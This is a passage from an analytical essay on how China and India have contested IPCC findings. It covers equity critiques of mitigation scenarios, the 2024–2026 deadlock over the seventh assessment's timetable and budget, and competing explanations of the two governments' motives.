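India welcomed the full report at the end but called the summary "factually incorrect" on several points. It complained that research from countries with 20 percent of the world's people was presented as representing everyone. China, which had supported many of India's requests, praised the panel's "scientific and objective spirit". By then China's annual emissions were the largest in the world, and its emissions per person were well above India's, so the two countries no longer had the same interest in these numbers.

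### Who grows richer in the scenarios

India's broadest complaint concerned the scenarios, the computer-generated futures the IPCC uses to work out how fast emissions must fall. India wanted the summary to list the scenarios' assumptions about equity. The United States replied that equity was an "inherently normative judgement" and needed no details. But a model that minimizes total cost also contains such a judgement, because it counts a dollar the same whether a rich person or a poor one loses it.

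After two weeks, governments agreed to state that about half of the scenarios relied on the cheapest emissions cuts worldwide, and that most made no explicit assumptions about global equity or environmental justice. This was a concession, but it left out what the scenarios implied for Africa or India. *Equity assessment of global mitigation pathways in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (Kanitkar, Mythri and Jayaraman, 2024) examined those implications. T. Jayaraman had also worked on the 2011 paper on carbon budgets by experts from Brazil, South Africa, India and China.

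Modelling teams had sent the IPCC 2,425 scenarios, and its authors assessed 1,202. To qualify, a scenario had to run to 2100, come from a quantitative model and report the three main greenhouse gases. The Indian researchers took the 556 that limited warming to between 1.5 and 2°C and divided the world into ten regions, so that they could tell rich regions from poor ones. In a briefing issued a year before the journal article, Jayaraman, Kanitkar and Mythri (2023) gave these results:

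- **Income.** In 2050 income per person is about $18,000 in South Asia and $9,000 in sub-Saharan Africa, in 2010 dollars adjusted for purchasing power. No developing region except China exceeds about $28,000, which is less than developed countries already have.
- **Energy.** The average North American uses about five times as much energy in 2050 as the average South Asian, and six to eight times as much as the average person in sub-Saharan Africa. These figures include renewable energy.
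- **Emissions.** In the strictest scenarios, which keep warming to about 1.5°C, every developing region starts cutting emissions by 2022, and some cut faster than rich regions do before 2030. Rich countries still burn more fossil fuel per person in 2050.
- **Carbon removal.** In the same scenarios, 65 to 85 percent of the carbon dioxide that people capture or store in forests and soils before emissions reach net zero is in developing countries.

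The energy result is the most damaging, because a limit on carbon might explain why poor regions burn little coal, but not why they should also have so little solar power.

Income inequality in the scenarios is harder to blame on climate policy. In most of these models, the modellers largely assume population and income growth at the start, so inequality in 2050 mainly reflects those assumptions. The Indian researchers describe the scenarios as restricting growth in developing countries, which suggests that emission cuts cause the restriction. To show that, they would have to compare each scenario with one that had the same assumptions but no cuts. They can still fairly object that the modellers could have assumed faster growth in poor countries but did not.

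Countries outside Annex I had about 81 percent of the world's people in 2005, so their 65 to 85 percent share of carbon removal is roughly in proportion to population, or even a little low. That share would be unfair only if countries should remove carbon according to how much they have emitted, as the researchers believe.

Kanitkar and colleagues also note that the scenarios are not a statistical sample, because teams volunteer them and a few teams volunteer many. An average of them therefore doesn't show what is likely or even typical. This applies to the researchers' own averages too, but not to their finding that *all* the scenarios leave the world highly unequal. They suggest studying the unusual scenarios instead of the average ones, since one of them may be both cheap and fair.

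### The modellers' reply

Modellers answer that a least-cost scenario shows where to cut emissions but does not settle who should pay. Suppose the world has to cut emissions by 100 million tonnes, which would cost $20 a tonne in a poor country or $60 a tonne in a rich one. The model puts the cuts in the poor country, at a total cost of $2 billion. If the rich country pays the bill, it saves $4 billion compared with cutting at home, and the poor country gets cleaner power plants for nothing.

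Shonali Pachauri, Setu Pelz and colleagues made this case in Science. The group included Youba Sokona of Mali, who had been a co-chair in Berlin and had led the talks on country labels in 2022. They called the IPCC's least-cost pathways "agnostic" about who should finance the investment. Their method keeps the least-cost cuts and applies several ideas of fairness to work out what each region ought to contribute.

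The logic is sound, but it depends on rich countries paying. Governments had accepted this condition in the 1995 IPCC summary, which allowed analysts to separate efficiency from equity but called this valid for policy only if institutions could share the costs appropriately. In 2022 delegates could not agree on how to count what rich countries had provided towards the $100 billion a year they had promised, and dropped the estimate of $79 billion for 2018 from the summary. A finance minister in a poor country has reason to be suspicious of a scenario that closes coal plants early but includes no payment for doing so.

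Payment also cannot resolve all of the Indian criticism. If South Asians use a fifth as much energy as North Americans in 2050, that gap exists no matter who paid for the power stations. Narrowing it requires scenarios in which poor regions use more energy and rich ones probably use less. Some modellers now accept that they should represent justice better, although no model will capture all of it.

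Kanitkar and Jayaraman (2025), in *Climate Justice and Equitable Futures*, asked whether a scenario can be fair and also meet the climate targets, and what the IPCC should do about it in its seventh assessment. The answer depends partly on what "fair" means. By the Indian team's 2011 figures, developing countries' equal share of the carbon budget, counting past emissions, already exceeded all that remained. A new scenario can therefore give their people far more energy, if most of it is clean, but not their full share of the carbon budget.

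## The dispute over the timing of the next IPCC reports, 2024–2026

Governments began the IPCC's seventh assessment in July 2023, and by December 2026 they had not agreed when to publish its three main reports. In every earlier round they had settled the timetable within two years. India, China, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kenya wanted more time, which would push at least one report into 2029. Small island states, European governments and many of the poorest countries wanted all three in 2028, when governments will next review their progress under the Paris Agreement. The countries seeking more time based their case on fairness and procedure, not on doubts about whether people are warming the planet.

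### What the reports could miss

Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the standoff describes the three stages of the second global stocktake. Governments and others submit information from November 2026, experts assess it between June 2027 and June 2028, and ministers decide on the conclusions at the summit in November 2028. These conclusions are supposed to guide the next national climate pledges, just as the conclusions of the first stocktake guided the pledges for 2035 after it ended in Dubai in 2023.

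Bill Hare, who heads the research group Climate Analytics and supports the earlier dates, told Carbon Brief that IPCC authors attended the workshops the first time and pushed back on countries' arguments. He said they could show that national pledges fell far short of the 1.5°C goal and that cutting emissions was relatively cheap. The finding on cost came from Working Group III, whose next report India and Saudi Arabia want published after the others and on the latest proposed date.

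Reports approved by June 2028 could inform the experts' stage of the stocktake. Those approved between July and October would miss that stage, but ministers would still have them in November. Matti Goldberg, who used to work for the climate convention's secretariat, thought even this was late, because some governments would say they had too little time to consider such a big report. Reports approved in 2029 would miss the stocktake altogether.

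### Six sessions without a timetable

At Istanbul in January 2024, governments agreed only that the synthesis report, which combines the three main reports, would appear in 2029. The United States and some island countries wanted the main reports by 2028. The Wire Science listed China, India, South Africa, Saudi Arabia, Kenya, Brazil, Argentina and Egypt among those with concerns about the faster schedule. The next session, in Sofia, also ended without agreement on when the main reports would appear. China, India, Saudi Arabia, Russia and South Africa said that a faster schedule would make it harder to include scientists from the global South, according to Changemakr Asia's *IPCC's input into key UN climate review at risk as countries clash*.

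Dawn reported that American envoys skipped the third session, held in the Chinese city of Hangzhou in February 2025. The Chinese hosts argued for a longer deadline, but at the last moment they brokered an interim deal that let work on the reports begin that year. Governments approved the outlines of the three reports after negotiating for nearly 40 hours at a stretch, according to *IPCC approves Working Group report outlines* (Bose, 2025). Many delegations from small islands and the least developed countries had to leave before the final decisions.

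In Lima that October, the scientists leading the assessment proposed that governments approve the reports in May, June and July 2028. After objections, two of them, including Zhang Xiaoye, the Chinese co-chair of Working Group I, offered a revised schedule with longer reviews and the second and third approvals moved to July and September. China's delegation said the new schedule would put "pressure" on developing countries. Zhang was therefore presenting a plan his own government resisted, as Qin Dahe had in Paris in 2007, also as a Chinese co-chair. Grenada called the revision a "compromise of a compromise", according to Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is 'unprecedented' in IPCC history* (2025).

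Jim Skea, the panel's chair, left the timetable off the provisional agenda for the Bangkok session in March 2026 because he saw no sign of flexibility. India and Saudi Arabia insisted on adding it. Templeton and Wilkins (2026) report in *Summary of the 64th Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* that India complained that the panel's executive committee had disregarded its proposals. Governments had created that committee after the error about Himalayan glaciers.

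The governments accused of stalling were the ones demanding a discussion. They had reason to if they wanted a later date, because until then the lack of a decision had not delayed the work. Governments approved one year's work at a time, and the authors kept drafting to a schedule that would have finished in July 2028. Governments that wanted to keep the 2028 date could therefore wait.

In Addis Ababa in October 2026, delegates came up with seven timetables and reduced them to four. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, gives the proposed months of approval:

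| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation | Ready for the November 2028 summit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | All three |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | Physical science and impacts |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | Physical science only |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | All three |

Option 1 is the revised schedule from Lima. Option 3 is based on what Saudi Arabia and India told Skea in a survey, although India objected to having its name attached to the option. Antigua and Barbuda had suggested finishing everything by April 2028, but that proposal was dropped. It was the only recent one that would have fully served the experts' stage of the stocktake. By October the two sides were mainly arguing about what ministers would have available at the summit. Skea suspended the session on the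 Friday evening with neither a timetable nor a budget agreed.

### The budget

The dispute over the timetable had also become a dispute over the budget. The rival schedules put author meetings and reviews at different times in 2027, so any budget for that year would favour one schedule over another. Saudi Arabia had warned in Bangkok that putting off the timetable might leave the panel without a budget, and some governments later objected to budget proposals because of the schedule they implied.

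Money was also short. A trust fund, filled mainly by voluntary contributions, pays for meetings and for experts from developing countries to attend them. It held 17.8 million Swiss francs at the start of 2025, then took in 1.2 million and spent 2.9 million in the first half of the year. The United States, which had provided 30 percent of direct contributions over the panel's history, gave nothing in those six months. Skea was less worried than some press coverage suggested, telling Carbon Brief in the spring that serious trouble would come only if low contributions coincided with high spending, and that other countries had stepped in during Donald Trump's first term.

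The more immediate danger in late 2026 was that, without an agreed budget, the secretariat could not legally spend even the money it had. The Chilean delegate Fabrice Lambert explained this in a post quoted in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the December talks. Governments met again online from 1 December, and early on 4 December they agreed on a partial budget for 2027. Skea called it a "severe compromise" that avoided a "precipice". The panel's press release was more cheerful, but Robert Vautard, Zhang's fellow co-chair, called the release "optimistic" and even "misleading" because work could continue only "under very difficult conditions", according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

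Governments postponed a decision on the timetable until a session in Singapore in March 2027. Skea had said in April that publishing all three reports by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. If he was right, the governments that wanted a later date have got one without persuading the others. He may have set the deadline partly to force a decision, and because the authors have kept working, a 2028 schedule might still be possible with some sacrifices. But disagreement, which had favoured the faster schedule, favours delay from 2027.

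### Whether the reports need more time

Kenya has made the case for delay most plainly. In Lima its delegation called a slower timetable a "great equaliser". Patricia Nying'uro, who handles IPCC business for the Kenyan government, said the faster timetable did not give developing countries enough time to do research, publish it and contribute properly. Researchers in poor countries find it harder to publish in academic journals, so a later cut-off date for the literature would let the IPCC consider more of their work.

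Supporters of 2028 replied that the schedule was not rushed. Saint Kitts and Nevis pointed out that the seventh assessment includes fewer special reports than the sixth. Luxembourg said that the pandemic had lengthened the sixth and that the fifth was the proper comparison. Climate Analytics (2025) put the length of the proposed cycle at about six and a half years, similar to the previous two.

Carbon Brief's list of past dates shows that each side is partly right. The figure of six and a half years includes the synthesis report. Governments approved the last of the three main reports 6 years after the start of the fifth assessment and 6 years and 6 months after the start of the sixth. Under Option 1 they would do so after 5 years and 2 months. Option 3 would take 6 years, the same as the fifth assessment, so on this measure India and Saudi Arabia are asking for quite an ordinary schedule.

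Past schedules give less support to the complaint that approval sessions would come too close together. Governments approved all three reports within about two months in 2001, three months in 2007, seven in 2013–14 and eight in 2021–22. Option 1 allows four months and Option 4 allows six. Option 3 would spread the sessions over 14 months, far longer than in any previous round. Approving a summary has become harder since 2001, as the record-long mitigation session of 2022 showed, so a small ministry might well want longer gaps. It is less clear why it would need eleven months between the first and second reports.

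Governments also complained that they would have to review drafts of different reports at the same time. Vautard answered that some of the overlap was intentional, so that experts could see two related drafts together. Skea said he "struggled to see" the problem. That answer makes more sense for a chapter author in Paris than for an official who handles all IPCC business alone, as one official in Delhi did in the 1990s.

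The literature argument is stronger in principle than in practice. Compared with Option 1, Option 3 would delay the second report by nine months and the third by ten. That would help researchers whose papers are nearly finished, but few could design, fund and publish a new study in that time. Working Group III has already drawn 52 percent of its authors from developing countries, which broadens the group assessing the literature but does not increase the share written by researchers in those countries. Governments also caused part of the shortage of time. They did not approve the outlines until Hangzhou, 19 months into the cycle, and the panel did not select authors until August 2025.

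All the main proposals put the physical science report in April or May 2028. India and Saudi Arabia would delay only the other two reports, which deal with the damage from climate change and with who should cut emissions. This suggests that the lack of research from poor countries may not be their only concern, although local studies do matter more for harvests, floods and energy use than for the physics of the atmosphere, and one report has to come first.

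### Independence and the "best available science"

India told the Lima session that the stocktake was "extraneous" to the IPCC and that no formal rule required the panel to align with it. In Addis Ababa, India's delegation said the panel's work went beyond monitoring particular climate negotiations. Saudi Arabia objected to a plan "driven by the political priorities of a select group". Russia said serving the stocktake was not the key to the panel's success.

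India is right that no rule requires the panel to align its reports with the five-yearly stocktakes. The panel considered the mismatch as early as 2017. A task group looked at shortening the panel's cycle to five years, lengthening it to ten with updates in between, or keeping it at seven and adding special reports, but could not agree on any of these. In 2023 governments at the Dubai summit invited the panel to consider how best to align with later stocktakes, but the invitation is not binding. Skea cited a rule that sessions should be coordinated "to the extent possible" with related international meetings, which is also fairly weak.

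Governments know when the stocktake ends, so choosing to publish after it is as political as choosing to publish before it. The panel's independence is therefore not a reason to prefer a later date. A panel that ignored the stocktake would publish when the reports were ready, and the authors have been working towards 2028.

The timing dispute reflects a disagreement about what counts as the "best available science", which governments promised under the Paris Agreement to consider in the stocktake. Hare told Carbon Brief there was a general consensus that the IPCC *is* the best available science, "the formal science, if you like". On that reading, a stocktake without the new reports on impacts and mitigation would lack the evidence it is supposed to consider. Governments now also dispute how closely summit texts should tie the phrase to the panel.

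Simon Stiell, who heads the climate convention's secretariat, told the Bangkok session that the 194 nations at the 2025 summit in Belém had stressed how much the stocktake needed the IPCC's work in order to draw on the best available science. This wording, which both sides could accept, treats the panel as important to the best available science without equating the two. At the Bangkok session, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia played down the reports as an input to the stocktake, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC* (2026).

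A looser definition would let governments choose their evidence. Kari De Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, noted that governments had submitted many other sources to the first stocktake, including UN reports on the gap between pledges and targets, updates from the International Energy Agency and Oxfam's work on climate finance. She thought such reports could support the IPCC's work. Hare feared that a gap in IPCC evidence would let in "so-called science". Neither outcome would require a government to reject an IPCC finding. A government that agrees with Indian researchers that the panel's scenarios are unfair to poor countries also has an honest reason not to call them the best available.

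The new reports might matter less than either side assumes. Goldberg expected them to put much more pressure on governments to agree on stronger language, but not to change their basic interests. A special report on cities, due in March 2027, will in any case cover some of the same material on cutting emissions.

### Divisions among developing countries

The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) noted that in Lima, governments on both sides cited the need to involve authors and officials from developing countries. Vanuatu argued that delay would itself exclude countries like it by depriving them of scientific information before important meetings. After the Addis Ababa session, a climate envoy from a Pacific island state called it a "travesty" that a handful of countries were holding up science needed to save lives, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026).

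In Lima, Nepal, the Gambia, Haiti and São Tomé and Príncipe, whose governments have some of the smallest budgets in the world, supported one of the 2028 schedules, as did Jamaica and the Bahamas. Their support counts against the argument about capacity. Lindsey Fielder-Cook, who observed the talks for the Quaker UN Office, pointed out that small islands and many least developed countries had not complained about reviewing drafts during holidays, although they had even fewer staff than the governments that did.

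The poorest countries are not united. Yemen backed Saudi Arabia's call in Bangkok for publication in 2028 and 2029, and Burundi wanted the timetable on the agenda. Algeria, Tunisia, Morocco, Zimbabwe and Jordan spoke against the revised schedule in Lima. Supporters of 2028 were in the majority there, but the Earth Negotiations Bulletin described their opponents as a "smaller, but growing" group. African governments have sided with Kenya and South Africa more often than with the islands. An island that expects to lose land to the sea has reason to want pressure on large emitters soon, while an African government whose country has few published climate studies may care more about being left out of the next report.

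The dispute has made the process less inclusive. The Hangzhou session ran more than 30 hours late, and small delegations missed the end. Some governments stayed away from Bangkok because the timetable was not on the agenda, but India, Saudi Arabia and others then had it added. Before the online session in December, more than 30 African countries warned the secretariat about unreliable electricity and internet connections. Hamid Abakar Souleymane, a negotiator from Chad, said that fewer than ten had managed to take part. The budget that governments were delaying also pays for experts from poor countries to travel.

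### Whether China and India have parted ways

Carbon Brief lists India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the loudest voices at Addis Ababa for publishing after the stocktake. It does not list China, although China had opposed the faster timetable at each of the first four sessions. In March 2025, Climate Analytics (2025) had named only India, Saudi Arabia and China as leading the resistance, and said the three had jointly proposed delaying the mitigation report until 2029.

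China has become less conspicuous, but there is little evidence that it has changed its position. In Bangkok it supported at least one of the statements by governments worried about absent delegations, which put it briefly on the same side as Canada and South Korea. It was not recorded among the governments that fought Skea's proposal to drop a planned task group on the timetable, but neither was Saudi Arabia, and nobody thinks the Saudis had changed sides. At the same session China joined India in demanding that the timetable be discussed and in backing the task group. The Jakarta Post's *UN climate experts hold tense Bangkok meet* (2026) still listed China among those arguing for 2029. Basu (2026) also listed it among those resisting the 2028 deadline, in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*, published in the Indian magazine Down To Earth the day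 after the December session.

The two governments therefore seem to agree on the date but differ in how openly they are willing to fight for it. In Hangzhou, China had argued for delay and then rescued the meeting. Three delegates there said Chinese officials took different positions in public and in closed sessions, according to a Climate Home report carried by the Pacific news service PINA. With the United States absent, China can gain a reputation for climate leadership while letting India and Saudi Arabia take the criticism for a delay it also wants. This motive is a guess, but it fits the record better than the idea that China changed its mind.

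India's emissions don easily explain its prominence, since China emits far more per person and has more to fear from a report on who should cut. India has complained about the IPCC's treatment of poor countries for longer and in more detail than China has. The 2028 summit may also have been a reason. In March 2026 journalists expected India to host it, and a host might not welcome a new mitigation report two months earlier. But a host might also want the best evidence available, so the expected location proves little about India's motives.

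### Doubt, fear or a real complaint

Doubt about the science is the least likely motive. In Addis Ababa, India referred to "the global challenge of anthropogenic global warming" and asked for rigorous information about it. India and Saudi Arabia have also accepted May 2028 for the physical science report, the one a government would most want to delay if it doubted that humans cause warming.

The explanation that these governments feared the consequences of the reports has more support. Delegates told Climate Home that China and some richer developing countries wanted the reports kept out of the stocktake because the findings would increase the pressure on them to cut emissions. The delegates were anonymous and may well have come from countries on the other side of the dispute. Yao Zhe of Greenpeace East Asia observed that the governments opposing the timetable were much the same ones that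 slowed negotiations on cutting emissions. The overlap is some evidence of this fear, but governments that share a sense of unfair treatment would also tend to take the same side in both disputes.

The complaint about inclusion also has some merit. Fielder-Cook, who had no stake in the date, thought the blocking governments had "serious and genuine concerns" about the lack of equity in climate models and about co-chairs who had not engaged enough with their proposals. She thought their complaints about timing and capacity could be overcome, and suspected these were a cover for things the governments would not say in public. De Pryck said that "clearly, there is obstruction," but that some of the comments on inclusivity were legitimate.

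One way to tell these motives apart is to offer a remedy. A government that mainly wants more time for its reviewers should soften its opposition when it gets some, while one that fears the findings should raise another objection. The Lima revision was a small test of this. It lengthened the reviews and delayed two approvals, one by a month and the other by two, but the same governments objected again, this time to overlaps with other reports and with climate negotiations. This is only weak evidence that they fear the findings, because the revision did nothing to help include research that poor countries had not yet published.

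A better test would keep the 2028 dates but offer money for developing-country reviewers and a later cut-off for papers from regions with few studies. If India and Kenya accepted, their main complaint was probably about inclusion. An equally informative test would give them all the time they want, on condition that authors present their draft findings on mitigation to the stocktake. Acceptance would be strong evidence that a government had not been trying to keep the findings from ministers. Refusal would be harder to interpret, because a government worried about quality might reasonably object to the use of unfinished work.

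Even without any new offer, governments' written comments on the drafts will provide some evidence of whether they had the capacity to review them. If Indian and Chinese officials send hundreds of detailed comments on overlapping drafts, a lack of capacity was not their obstacle, although it might still be one for Kenya or Chad. The panel will publish the comments only when the reports are complete.

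## Changed beliefs or changed interests: the cases compared

Only one of the seven disputes was mainly about whether people were warming the planet. In the others, Chinese and Indian objectors argued about how to count emissions, how bad the damage would be, what economists had assumed or when to publish.

| Dispute | What they disputed | Who objected | Stated ground | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
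| India's emissions, 1990–1999 | Counting and assigning emissions | Indian campaigners and scientists | Everyone has an equal share of natural sinks; foreign data were wrong | The IPCC lowered its estimate for rice fields; no agreement on sinks |
| Climate convention, 1988–1992 | Assigning emissions | Both governments | Rich countries caused the problem | Common but differentiated responsibilities, without liability |
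| Human causation, 2001–2007 | Attribution, then severity of impacts | Chinese delegates | The evidence did not justify the stated confidence | China approved a stronger finding; governments cut some supporting text |
| Himalayan glaciers, 2009–2010 | Severity of impacts | India's environment minister | No evidence for the 2035 date or for a link to warming | The IPCC withdrew the date but not the link |
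| Carbon budgets, 2009–2011 | Assigning emissions | Chinese scientists, then experts from four countries | Equal rights to emit, counting the past | Governments adopted no formula |
| Mitigation reports, 1995–2022 | Economics and scenarios | India, China and others | Unequal values of life, country labels, unfair scenarios | Governments added caveats and deleted figures |
| Timing of the next reports, 2024–2026 | Procedure and timing | India, Saudi Arabia, Kenya, China and others | Too little time for poor countries | Unsettled; talks resume in March 2027 |

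The table understates doubt a little, because Ding Zhongli's group questioned how sensitive the climate is to carbon dioxide while it was dividing up the carbon budget. The table also shows that the two countries did not follow a single path from doubting the science to demanding fairness. Indians contested how emissions were counted a decade before a Chinese official attacked the finding that humans were causing climate change. By then, China had been blaming rich countries for eleven years.

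Scholars have attributed the two governments' conduct to what experts taught them, what they stood to gain, their concern for their standing, and their distrust of the institutions that produced the science. Most combine at least two of these explanations.

### What experts taught officials

The political scientist Peter Haas developed the idea of an *epistemic community* in the early 1990s. *'Neutral' experts?* (Rietig 2014) summarizes it as a group of experts who share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence and a policy they want governments to adopt. Such a group changes policy by advising officials or becoming officials.

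Most work applying this idea to China and India is about China. Stensdal (2014), in *Chinese climate change policy 1988-2013*, describes a government that treated climate change as a matter for scientists and diplomats in the late 1980s, as a development issue a decade later and as a national priority by 2007. She attributes this shift to a coalition of climate advocates that used its accumulated knowledge to influence policy, helped by China's social and economic conditions. Jost Wübbeke, in *The power of advice* (2010), a report from the Norwegian research institute FNI, found that semi-official institutes and certain universities could have a very high impact. He considered their administrative links and personal ties as well as the quality of their knowledge, since access to a minister helps an adviser whether or not the advice is right.

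The best-documented episode began in June 2005, when the senior meteorologist Ye Duzheng, the glaciologist Qin Dahe and other academicians wrote to the Communist Party's Central Committee to propose a national expert committee on climate change. The government set one up in early 2007, and most of its members were meteorologists and atmospheric physicists. Under Ding Yihui, the committee worked out what the IPCC's 2007 assessment implied for China, for negotiators to use at Copenhagen.

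In 2019 Xie Zhenhua stepped down as China's climate envoy and became senior adviser to a research group at Tsinghua University, which calculated the technology and money China would need to become carbon neutral. In September 2020 Xi Jinping announced the goal of neutrality by 2060. *Shaping China's Climate Change Epistemic Community* describes both events and concludes that these experts persuaded the leadership to act. But it relies on three careers chosen as illustrations, and Xie was a senior official for nearly all of his. If the experts include officials, it is hard to tell who persuaded whom. The energy engineer He Jiankun, a member of the Tsinghua group, said that the question had moved from why China should cut emissions to how, so by 2020 the experts were mostly supplying methods to people who already wanted them.

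Lai objects that expert advice seems to have grown steadily, while China's policy moved back and forth. In his account, China resisted until 2005, became more cooperative up to 2011, and was uncompromising from 2012 to 2014. It then championed the Paris Agreement, but launched carbon-heavy projects in 2020. Learning does not easily explain these swings. However, Lai measures willingness to cut emissions, and a government can be convinced of the danger and still build coal plants during an economic slump.

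Lai's own explanation is that Chinese leaders concede more once they have consolidated power and when they worry less about growth. The point about growth fits the Paris years poorly. Lai rates concern about growth as "very high" both before 2006 and from 2015 to 2019, although policy in the two periods was nearly opposite.

A government may also consult experts without being persuaded by them. According to *Experts and the science-policy interface in China's climate policy* (Chen, 2022), experts give China's negotiators "ammunition" for arguments with foreign counterparts. At home, policymakers receive enough scientific advice but also weigh political considerations when they decide.

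### Pollution, energy, credits and industry

Lai cites a 2007 study by Gørild Heggelund that ranked the influences on China's climate policy. The need for energy to support rapid growth came first, followed by vulnerability to climate change, income from carbon credits and international pressure. Vulnerability matters to a government only if it believes the climate is changing, so this interest depends on a belief.

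*Bureaucratic Land Rush* (Conrad 2010) gives a similar account with dates. In the early 1990s, Chinese officials thought about climate change almost entirely in terms of what cutting emissions would cost. By the end of the decade, better science had given them a more specific idea of the damage to expect. Water and air pollution reached the top of the political agenda at about the same time, and climate change rose with them. From the early 2000s, leaders also came to think that China's model of growth could not last, given its resources and pollution.

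China had an acute energy problem. Its emissions from fossil fuels grew by 15.6 percent a year between 2002 and 2005, or more than half in three years, according to figures Lai cites. The Five-Year Plan's target of using 20 percent less energy per unit of output would limit total energy use only modestly. An economy growing by 10 percent a year, roughly China's average since 1978, expands by 61 percent in five years, so it would use 29 percent more energy even if it met the target. Energy produced about 78 percent of China's greenhouse gases in 2005, according to official figures Chen compiled. Burning less coal therefore served fuel security, cleaner air and climate policy at once, and the cabinet did not have to rank these goals.

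Carbon credits came from the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism. If a Chinese power company built a wind farm instead of a coal plant, it could sell the avoided emissions as credits, and the rich country that bought them could count them towards its own target. The Chinese and Indian governments both distrusted the scheme at first. Nachiappan writes that India accepted it at Kyoto in 1997, once it was clear that the mechanism could bring money and technology without indirectly imposing commitments. China created an office to manage its projects in 2004.

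The renewable energy industry developed later still. In 2010 the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Climate policies after Copenhagen* described China's environmental technology sector as "emerging" and warned that it might dominate wind, solar and batteries. By 2026 China had over 80 percent of the world's solar module manufacturing, according to *Cooperation Amid Constraint* (Nachiappan, Ramamurthi and Xavier, 2026).

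| Gain | When it arrived | What the governments had already accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon credits | Created in 1997; 255 Chinese projects had approval by the end of 2006 | Both: that human emissions will warm the planet (1992). China: that they had "likely" caused most recent warming (2001) |
| Less pollution, saved energy | On China's agenda by the late 1990s; binding energy target in 2006 | The same |
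| Solar and battery exports | Emerging in 2010, dominant by 2026 | China: that human causation was "very likely" (2007) |

Acceptance of the basic physics came before all these gains, so they cannot have caused it. They better explain why both governments later did more about emissions, though in China a government reorganization may also have been a cause. From 1998 to 2003, the country's planners coordinated climate policy while a rival commission controlled energy, and Conrad says the policy was virtually stalled. The government then broke up the commission and gave its energy departments to the planners, which could have allowed policies that officials had wanted for years to go ahead.

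The gains also did not always lead to the conduct one would expect. China was earning money from carbon credits in early 2007, but in Paris it still resisted the finding on human causation. It now sells the equipment other countries need to cut emissions, so it should welcome a report that strengthens the case for buying more. Yet it has wanted the next mitigation report delayed. Either China fears pressure on its own emissions more than it values the sales, or the officials who handle the IPCC do not act on behalf of the solar industry.

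### Why fair shares make acceptance cheap

A government that admits a danger usually expects to pay for dealing with it. Under an equity framing, which treats climate change as a question of fair shares, it can expect other countries to pay instead.

Suppose the invented countries Tarsia and Norland are the only two in the world. As before, Tarsia's 200 million people emit 600 million tonnes a year and Norland's 50 million emit 500 million. Scientists say the total must fall from 1,100 million tonnes to 800 million. Cutting a tonne costs $20, and so does a permit to emit one.

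If both countries have to cut emissions by the same percentage, Tarsia must cut about 164 million tonnes, at a cost of $3.3 billion a year. If every person instead gets an equal allowance of 3.2 tonnes, Tarsia is entitled to 640 million tonnes, which is 40 million more than it needs. It can sell the surplus for $800 million. This gives Tarsia's finance minister a reason to quote its scientists, even though they have learned nothing new. The allowance would be worthless if emissions did no harm, so stronger evidence of harm strengthens Tarsia's claim.

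The effect wears off as a country grows. If Tarsia's emissions rise to 5 tonnes per person, it exceeds the same allowance by 360 million tonnes and owes $7.2 billion. It can then question the science again or look for a rule that gives it a larger allowance, for example by counting emissions since 1900. China's position changed in roughly this way between 1990 and 2010, and its scientists proposed such a rule. India has emitted so much less per person that a simple equal share still suits it.

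Neither government ever received an allowance of this kind. At Kyoto they got an exemption from targets, plus the credits, so admitting the danger had few drawbacks for them while the exemption lasted. The protocol's targets covered only the years to 2012, so a Chinese official in Paris in 2007 could reasonably have worried about how a strong finding would affect the treaty after that.

Navroz Dubash, the Indian scholar who defended the IPCC's approval process in 2014, has written about equity and *co-benefits*, the gains for development and climate that a single policy can bring. Better buses, for instance, save commuters time, clean the air and reduce emissions. Equity makes the danger easier to admit, and co-benefits make it easier to act on. India's national action plan of 2008 combined them, with measures meant to reduce emissions while supporting growth. Dubash told CPR, the Delhi institute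 that became the anchor for India's official long-term emissions strategy, that much of his team's work was "framing and narrative setting". Such framing can win over a transport ministry that has no opinion about the climate. It also makes the ministry's beliefs harder to detect, because a minister would buy the same buses whether convinced about climate change or indifferent to it.

### Standing and blame

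Some of China's early participation had little to do with the climate. After the army crushed the Tiananmen protests in 1989, Conrad writes, fear of isolation drove the leadership to join the climate talks and present China as an active member of the international community. China could join without believing in climate change, but its officials still had to read the science and prepare a position on it.

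Accounts that use fear of blame to explain what China and India did around the Copenhagen summit of December 2009 are popular, but they often get the order of events wrong. Lai describes China's policy as progressive "after being blamed in Copenhagen", but China had announced its target for carbon intensity, the emissions per unit of output, in November 2009, before the summit. Nachiappan presents India's action plan as partly a response to scrutiny after Copenhagen, but the plan dates from 2008, the year before the summit. Both governments may have anticipated the criticism, but that is a weaker claim and could explain almost any concession made before a large meeting.

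China's behaviour at the Copenhagen summit also counts against the idea that it put its international standing first. *China in Copenhagen* (Conrad 2012), which draws on interviews with officials from three ministries, finds that Beijing's interests had clearly changed at home but that it hesitated to change its position abroad. China had an ambitious domestic programme to advertise, yet it left the summit with a reputation for obstruction. A government that cared most about its image would have found a way to avoid that.

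Concern for international standing better explains small concessions made in front of many other delegations, such as China's retreat in Paris in 2007 and its rescue of the Hangzhou meeting in 2025. A senior international post could also bring influence at home. Qin Dahe became co-chair of the IPCC's physical science group in 2002 and head of China's meteorological agency soon afterwards, and Conrad thinks his reputation helped the agency regain some of the influence over climate policy it had lost to the planners.

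### Distrust of the institutions

Another possibility is that there was little disbelief to overcome. In this account, officials and experts mostly accepted the physics but objected to who had written the reports, whose data the reports used and which questions they left out. Kandlikar and Sagar's interviews fit this account well, and so does Frank Biermann's *Big Science, Small Impacts -- in the South?*. Haas himself moved some way towards it in *The Epistemic Authority of Solution-Oriented Global Environmental Assessments* (2017), where he argued that the influence of assessments that evaluate solutions rests on their legitimacy.

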